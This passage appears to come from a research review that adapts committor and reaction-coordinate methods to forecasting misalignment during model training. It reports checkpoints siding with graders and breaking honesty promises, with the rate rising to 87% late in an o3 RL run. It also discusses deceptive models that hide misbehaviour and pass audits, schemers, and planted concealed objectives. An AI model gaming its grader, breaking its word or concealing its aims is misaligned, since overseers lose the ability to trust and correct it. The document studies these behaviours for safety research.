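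### Grader-siding during one o3 run

Reward seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the two agree. Telling the model in a prompt that they disagree doesn't work well either. The model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents:

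1. Write about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards one choice, such as double quotes in computer code, and about as many in which users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks that don't mention the preferences.
4. Compare how often each copy makes the choice.

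If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader favours the choice and $R_2$ is the rate when the other party does, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model chooses what the grader prefers over what people prefer. The documents describe only the preferences of people and graders, not how AI models act, so the model can't just imitate a described behavior.

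Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities, without safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader trended upward during the run, averaged over three coding-style questions and 14 evaluations. The gaps changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader. This control is important because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have shown larger gaps for every pair.

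In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates of promise-breaking:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each rate is based on about 300 answers, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. However, both checkpoints come from one run, and the error bars don't include random variation from the document training.

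$\Delta$ is a good candidate for a progress variable because it can detect a change that ordinary monitoring misses. The two o3 checkpoints hardly differed on evaluations designed to elicit reward seeking, although the tasks were not the same as in the promise test. They reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. $\Delta$ also depends on the model's current weights, unlike Nghiem and colleagues' drift monitor, which had the flaw of measuring distance from a starting point.

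So far, though, $\Delta$ is only known to rise with the number of training steps. To be a reaction coordinate, it would have to predict which of several runs at the same step will later produce a model that acts against its developers. Testing this would take a lot of computation, because the three style features require six fine-tuned copies, each trained on about 20 million tokens, for every checkpoint and pair of parties. The trend also varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

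### When the end states have the wrong labels

A committor needs defined end states, and deception makes them hard to define. If researchers call a model acceptable when it passes an alignment test, they will misclassify deceptive models that pass. More runs don't remove this error. Suppose 20% of the continuations from one checkpoint end in misaligned models, all of which fail the test. From another checkpoint, 60% end in misaligned models, but nine in ten of those hide it and pass. The measured rates are 20% and 6%, so the more dangerous checkpoint looks safer. A network fitted to these outcomes would learn a coordinate that predicts detected misalignment, which is only part of the total.

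Training has the same limitation, because if deceptive and honest answers earn equal rewards, $g$ is zero in Beam's equation and the deceptive share does not change. Penalizing visible misbehavior can make matters worse if the model learns only what graders check. The test score would then appear to recover while the model moved from open to hidden misbehavior.

Reward seeking and deception are also different end states. Some models may seek reward for its own sake, while others may seek it to protect a different goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the second kind, which it calls schemers, needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might fade and leave a plain reward seeker. If this is right, a model could be a schemer partway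 through a run but not at the end, and two labels would be too few.

### Planted objectives and internal measurements

Researchers can get reliable labels by training a model to have a known objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit known biases in the reward models used for training and to conceal that it does so. Known objectives can also reveal flaws in a measurement method. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, such as users or the developer, then tested a simpler version of their method, using documents that described one party's preference at a time. The results were about the same whichever party the documents described, because the models treated that preference as shared by the party they were trained to please. Putting two parties in conflict fixed this, and on short Python tasks the method then correctly identified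 the party each model was trained to please.

Planting an objective in a model provides an end state to study, but not the route by which a model would reach it naturally. A model that learned to conceal something from a curated dataset may have passed through quite different weights from one that discovered concealment during RL. Detection rates measured on planted deceivers may also not hold for natural ones. Suppose an auditor flags 5% of honest models and 50% of planted deceivers, and flags 14% of the models from some checkpoint. If natural deceivers are as easy to catch as planted ones, 20% of the models are deceptive. If the auditor catches only 20% of natural deceivers, 60% of the models are deceptive.

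Rosu and Wang's later reward schemes produced a much better auditor, a small model that matched a much larger one and also worked on targets with fine-tuned behaviors. They had to include targets with no hidden behavior to keep false alarms rare. Labels matter most for models hardened to resist auditing, but Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark, AuditBench, on which current auditing systems largely failed against such models.

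Measuring activations avoids relying on the model's output. Højmark and colleagues describe findings from Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled RL episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unverbalized reasoning about graders increased over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. The steering result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

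A model can detect a grader and still give honest answers, so grader awareness doesn't establish deception. Researchers need labelled examples to build and check a probe for deception, and these will probably come from models with planted objectives. A probe that works early in training can fail later if the model's representation of deception changes. Researchers could check for this by planting the same objective in copies of several checkpoints and testing whether the original probe still detects it.

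## How could a candidate coordinate be tested by restarting training?

A reaction coordinate has to predict outcomes while they still depend on chance. Researchers can adapt the chemists' shooting method to models by continuing training many times from one checkpoint, with a new random data order each time. The share of restarts that end in misalignment estimates the checkpoint's committor.

### The committor of a checkpoint

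Let $z_t$ be everything that the rest of the run depends on at step $t$: the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the training examples not yet used. If $m$ is the measured misalignment rate, $c$ the threshold and $T$ the final step, the committor is

$$q_t(z) = P\big(m(w_T) \ge c \mid z_t = z\big).$$

A molecule has unlimited time to reach A or B, but a training run ends at a fixed step, so the same weights can have different committors at different steps. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero and the model follows plain SGD with a constant average gradient and constant noise. Halfway through, a quarter of the total drift and an eighth of the random variance remain. After 90% of the steps, only 1% of the drift and 0.1% of the variance remain, so almost every checkpoint by then has a committor near 0 or 1.

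Changing the deadline usually also changes the learning-rate schedule. When *BLOCK-EM* extended training beyond one pass through the data, it replaced a learning rate that decayed to zero with a constant rate of half the original starting value. The constant rate gives about the same total movement in the first pass, but the two schedules define different committors.

A restart should reshuffle only the examples the model has not yet seen, because reshuffling the full dataset would show it some examples twice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so 2,840 examples remain after 20 steps. After 40 steps only 280 remain, so reshuffling can change very little.

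It's less clear how much the optimiser's state matters. With a common setting, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, far longer than a 43-step run, so resetting the average at a restart changes the size of the next steps. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) tested this on grokking networks spliced from two runs. Its main results were the same whether Adam's averages came from either parent or started from zero. But a checkpoint with a committor near one half may be more sensitive, and the averages are easy to save.

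Hardware also adds some randomness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model twice with the same seed, code and settings. The two runs were 1.12 apart at the end, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds. This isn't a problem for a committor, which averages over all the noise, but repeating a run once with the original data order doesn't show what a checkpoint was bound to do.

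### When every run ends the same way

A checkpoint's committor equals the average committor one step later, as it does for molecules. The average of $q_t$ over all runs from the same starting point therefore stays at its initial value $q_0$ throughout training. If every run on harmful data ends misaligned, then $q_0 = 1$ and every later checkpoint also has a committor of 1, so there is no variation against which to test a candidate coordinate.

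Harmful medical advice, which misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, is probably such a case. But getting the same result from a few seeds doesn't prove it. If three out of three runs end misaligned, the true chance of misalignment could still be as low as 0.37 at the 95% confidence level.

When $q_0$ is between 0 and 1, the committors of different runs start out equal and spread apart until each is 0 or 1. The share of the outcome that the first $t$ steps have settled is

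$$D_t = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_t)}{q_0(1-q_0)},$$

which rises from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any individual committor. If $q_0 = 0.5$, two continuations of the same checkpoint end the same way with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D_t$. Agreement in 75% of pairs would mean that half the outcome is settled.

### Working near the threshold

One remedy is to find a setting in which the outcome varies between seeds, for instance by diluting the harmful data or lowering the learning rate. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports such a setting for grokking. At one training fraction, 11 of 16 networks generalised within 40,000 epochs, while none of 16 did at a smaller fraction.

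Reward hacking may offer another test case. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen models with RL on coding problems whose graders had known loopholes. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. The onset varied between repeats of the same recipe, so if the final step were set at the median onset, the committor at the start of training would be about one half.

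In both examples, the committor might measure only how quickly a run reaches the outcome. The 11 networks generalised between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, and the other five may have needed longer. A coordinate that predicts which runs will reach the outcome by a deadline is useful for warning, but it doesn't show that some runs would never reach it.

A $q_0$ of 0.5 can also be an artifact of putting the threshold in the middle of a continuous range. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times with different seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A threshold of 0.78 would divide these models into two groups that hardly differ. If the final scores have a single peak, it makes more sense to predict the score itself.

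### Restarting on benign data

The other remedy is to leave the harmful run as it is, restart its checkpoints on benign data, and check whether the model recovers. This measures how reversible the damage is, and a coordinate that predicts reversibility may not predict where harmful training leads, or vice versa. In the double-well example, a strong enough pull from harmful data removes the left valley, so a model at $x=-0.2$ is certain to end on the right. If benign data remove the pull, the same model has an 80% chance of returning to the left.

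Restarting training on benign data may be uninformative too, because nearly every model seems to recover. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that misalignment fell steeply on benign data however long the harmful phase had lasted. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues retrained misaligned models on aligned data from 12 combinations of subject and task. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, even when they didn't match the original harmful data.

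A shorter benign phase might leave some models misaligned, but the details of the restart would then matter. Rao and colleagues showed that apparent recovery can depend on the length of the answers. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), benign training erased a planted behavior more thoroughly when it continued the same LoRA adapter than when it used a fresh adapter or changed all the weights.

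Recovery can also be incomplete without ordinary questions revealing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but a system prompt about coding raised the rate tenfold, to 0.41%. At that rate, 400 answers would include fewer than two misaligned ones on average, so the outcome test needs many answers as well as prompts that elicit the behavior.

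### Earlier restart experiments

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the basic procedure in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained image classifiers for $k$ steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different data order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two finished networks. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the network as stable from step $k$.

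| Network and data | Stable after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, which could produce this pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length schedule after each copy, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

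Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the first two or three epochs determine which low-loss region a network ends in. They also counted how often two copies classified the same test image differently. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, kept the data order the same and instead slightly changed the weights of one copy. Changing even a single weight early in training made the copies diverge. Because this design removes the noise from data order, it measures how sensitive training is to a small change in the weights, not how probable an outcome is.

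These experiments could not locate a behavioral onset, because they compared copies with each other, not with a behavioral threshold. Two misaligned models may lie in different low-loss regions, and an aligned model and a misaligned one may lie in the same region. Similarity also has no single cut-off. In *Flat oceans* (2026), sibling networks that split at epoch 50 shared 60% of the weight directions that have no effect on them, and those that split at epoch 250 shared 75%.

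The early dates in the table may not carry over to fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though more pretraining made some language models less stable. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that training noise alone led fine-tuned language models to different low-loss regions. This suggests that data order can affect more than the timing.

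### Do matching checkpoints have matching futures?

*Training, learning and inference* (2026) compared 13 training runs of a small language model. It matched states from different runs on loss, accuracy and step, and counted pairs as counterexamples if their later abilities diverged. The states in such a pair might have differed in a way these measures missed, or they might have diverged by chance afterward. Only repeated restarts can distinguish these two explanations.

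*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) came closest to testing candidate coordinates with restarts. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs of a small transformer on modular addition and continued training from each one three times. Each continuation was paired with another that used the same data order but tripled the weight decay for 200 steps. The outcome was the difference in test loss between the paired continuations, on a logarithmic scale.

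After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in this outcome, and chance after the restart accounted for the other 7%. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53%. A checkpoint's future response is therefore a measurable property, but measuring it over a longer horizon takes more restarts.

Truong then tested 15 descriptors of the weights, activations and gradients on a larger set of runs. Within a run, the descriptors predicted part of the response that weight norm and losses did not, explaining 10–18% of the remaining variance in runs left out of the fit. Between runs, using them to find checkpoints that would respond alike reduced the mismatch by 16.1%, but placebos did nearly as well. Truong made the placebos by keeping the part of each descriptor that norm and loss can predict and swapping the rest between runs. Their median reduction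 was 12.9%, and 30% of them matched or beat the real descriptors.

This suggests that a coordinate may work along one run but fail to compare different runs. The test could also have been too insensitive. When Truong planted an artificial signal, the test detected it reliably only when it was almost eight times as strong as the descriptors' own signal. Truong also measured the response to a brief disturbance, not which of two end states a run would reach. No published experiment appears to have measured a committor for misalignment.

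### Sampling whole trajectories

Transition path sampling has reached neural networks, but for another purpose. Mair, Rose and Garrahan (2023), in *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, wanted a group of networks that vote on each answer. They treated the group as a chain $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_\tau$ and sampled chains with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert^2 - s\sum_t L(\theta_t)\Big].$$

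The first term keeps neighbouring networks similar, and the second favours a low total loss. The sampler proposes new weights for one network at a time and tends to accept changes that lower the loss. Standard shooting would redraw a long stretch of the chain at once, and the computation required would grow exponentially with the chain's length.

That paper used 2,048 of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mair, Causer and Garrahan (2023), in *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, used all 60,000 and cut the computation about a hundredfold by estimating the loss from small batches. In both papers, the position $t$ in the chain identifies a member of the group, not a training step. The chains come from a random walk biased toward low loss and have no state A or B, so they can't show when a training run changes its behavior.

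A version for real training would keep the first $t$ steps of a misaligned run, redraw the data order for the remaining steps, and accept the new run if it also ends misaligned. This needs no backward simulation. The acceptance rate at a given checkpoint is the committor.

### A protocol

Suppose the candidate $\xi$ is an activation direction, measured on fixed prompts. A test could proceed as follows:

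1. **Pilot runs.** Train 40 models from the same weights with different data orders. Adjust the share of harmful data until roughly half end misaligned, and check that the final scores form two groups.
2. **Definitions.** Fix the final step, the schedule, the evaluation and the threshold before restarting anything.
3. **Timing.** Restart each pilot run once from several different steps. Choose a step at which about half the outcome is settled, using the agreement between each restart and its original run.
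4. **Checkpoints.** Train 200 new models up to that step and save their full state. Use the pilot runs to estimate the value of $\xi$ at which half the runs end misaligned, and keep the 20 checkpoints closest to it.
5. **Restarts.** Continue each of the 20 checkpoints 20 times, reshuffling the unused data.
6. **Histogram.** Plot the share of misaligned restarts for each checkpoint.

The first step needs frequent, early checkpoints because in Nadaf's runs on bad advice, misalignment was already above its final level a quarter of the way through the data. The fourth step uses 200 partial runs to get a close match on $\xi$. If the values of $\xi$ follow a bell curve centred on the halfway value, the nearest 20 of 200 runs lie within about 0.13 standard deviations of it, compared with 0.67 for the nearest 20 of 40.

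For a good coordinate, the measured shares differ only by counting error, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20} \approx 0.11$ at $q = 0.5$. If the true committors were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measured shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The test would detect a spread of 0.13 in the true values about four times in five. The test is small by chemists' standards. *Computing the Committor with the Committor* (2024) ran 100 simulations from each of 500 configurations to check a coordinate on a two-dimensional test problem.

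The same 400 restarts could instead cover 200 checkpoints, with two restarts each. This design works well for fitting a new coordinate but poorly for detecting a small spread. With a true spread of 0.13, pairs would agree 53% of the time rather than 50%, a difference within the sampling error for 200 pairs.

A candidate also has to improve on simpler predictors. Researchers could restart a second set of 20 checkpoints, chosen at random from several steps, and predict the outcomes from training loss, step number and current misalignment rate. They would then add $\xi$ and see whether the predictions improve. Truong's placebo is a useful control because a candidate that only follows the training loss can seem to add information.

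All forecasts should be for runs that were not used to choose or fit $\xi$. The 400 restarts come from only 20 checkpoints, so splitting them at random would put restarts from the same checkpoint in both the fitting and test sets. A test on a new dataset should keep $\xi$ the same but needs its own pilot runs, because the share of harmful data at which seeds disagree will differ.

If the candidate is a direction in weight space, researchers can also shift the checkpoints along it and, for comparison, equally far in random directions. With 400 restarts for each kind of shift, they could distinguish a difference of about 0.07 in the average committor from noise.

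### What it would cost

Running 20 restarts from each of 20 checkpoints takes 200 GPU-hours if each restart takes 30 minutes, which is a reasonable assumption for a short LoRA run. If 5,400 examples average 500 tokens, training a 14-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly $2.3\times10^{17}$ operations. An A100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about 30 minutes. Restarts from halfway through training need half that time, which leaves some time for generating answers. The pilot runs, one round of timing restarts, and the 200 partial runs add about 90 GPU-hours, and the comparison with simpler predictors adds another 200.

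Reinforcement learning takes far more compute. Deng and colleagues report using about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours for 325 runs on models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, or roughly 28 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, 400 full-length continuations would take about 11,000 GPU-hours.

The short-piece methods that Weare and Dinner favour could reduce the computation, because each checkpoint would need only a few more steps of training. Running five steps instead of the remaining 20 would take a quarter of the computation. However, the fitted committor would have to depend on a few summary variables, and Truong's results suggest that such variables may not mean the same thing in every run.

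The full protocol takes too much computation to run on frontier models. Restarting each of 20 checkpoints 20 times from halfway through training takes as much computation as 200 complete training runs. Even if the restarts cover only the last 1% of training, they take as much as four complete runs. Rare outcomes require even more restarts, because if a checkpoint has a 1% chance of ending misaligned, 20 restarts will all miss the misalignment 82% of the time.

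A developer with a single frontier run would have to take the coordinate from smaller models. Some evidence suggests that forecasts can transfer this way. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. It tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or another failure on each prompt, and how each batch changes them. For eight unseen recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. They started every simulation from the untrained model's behavior. Starting the simulator from a checkpoint's behavior instead would give a predicted committor, which a few real restarts could check.
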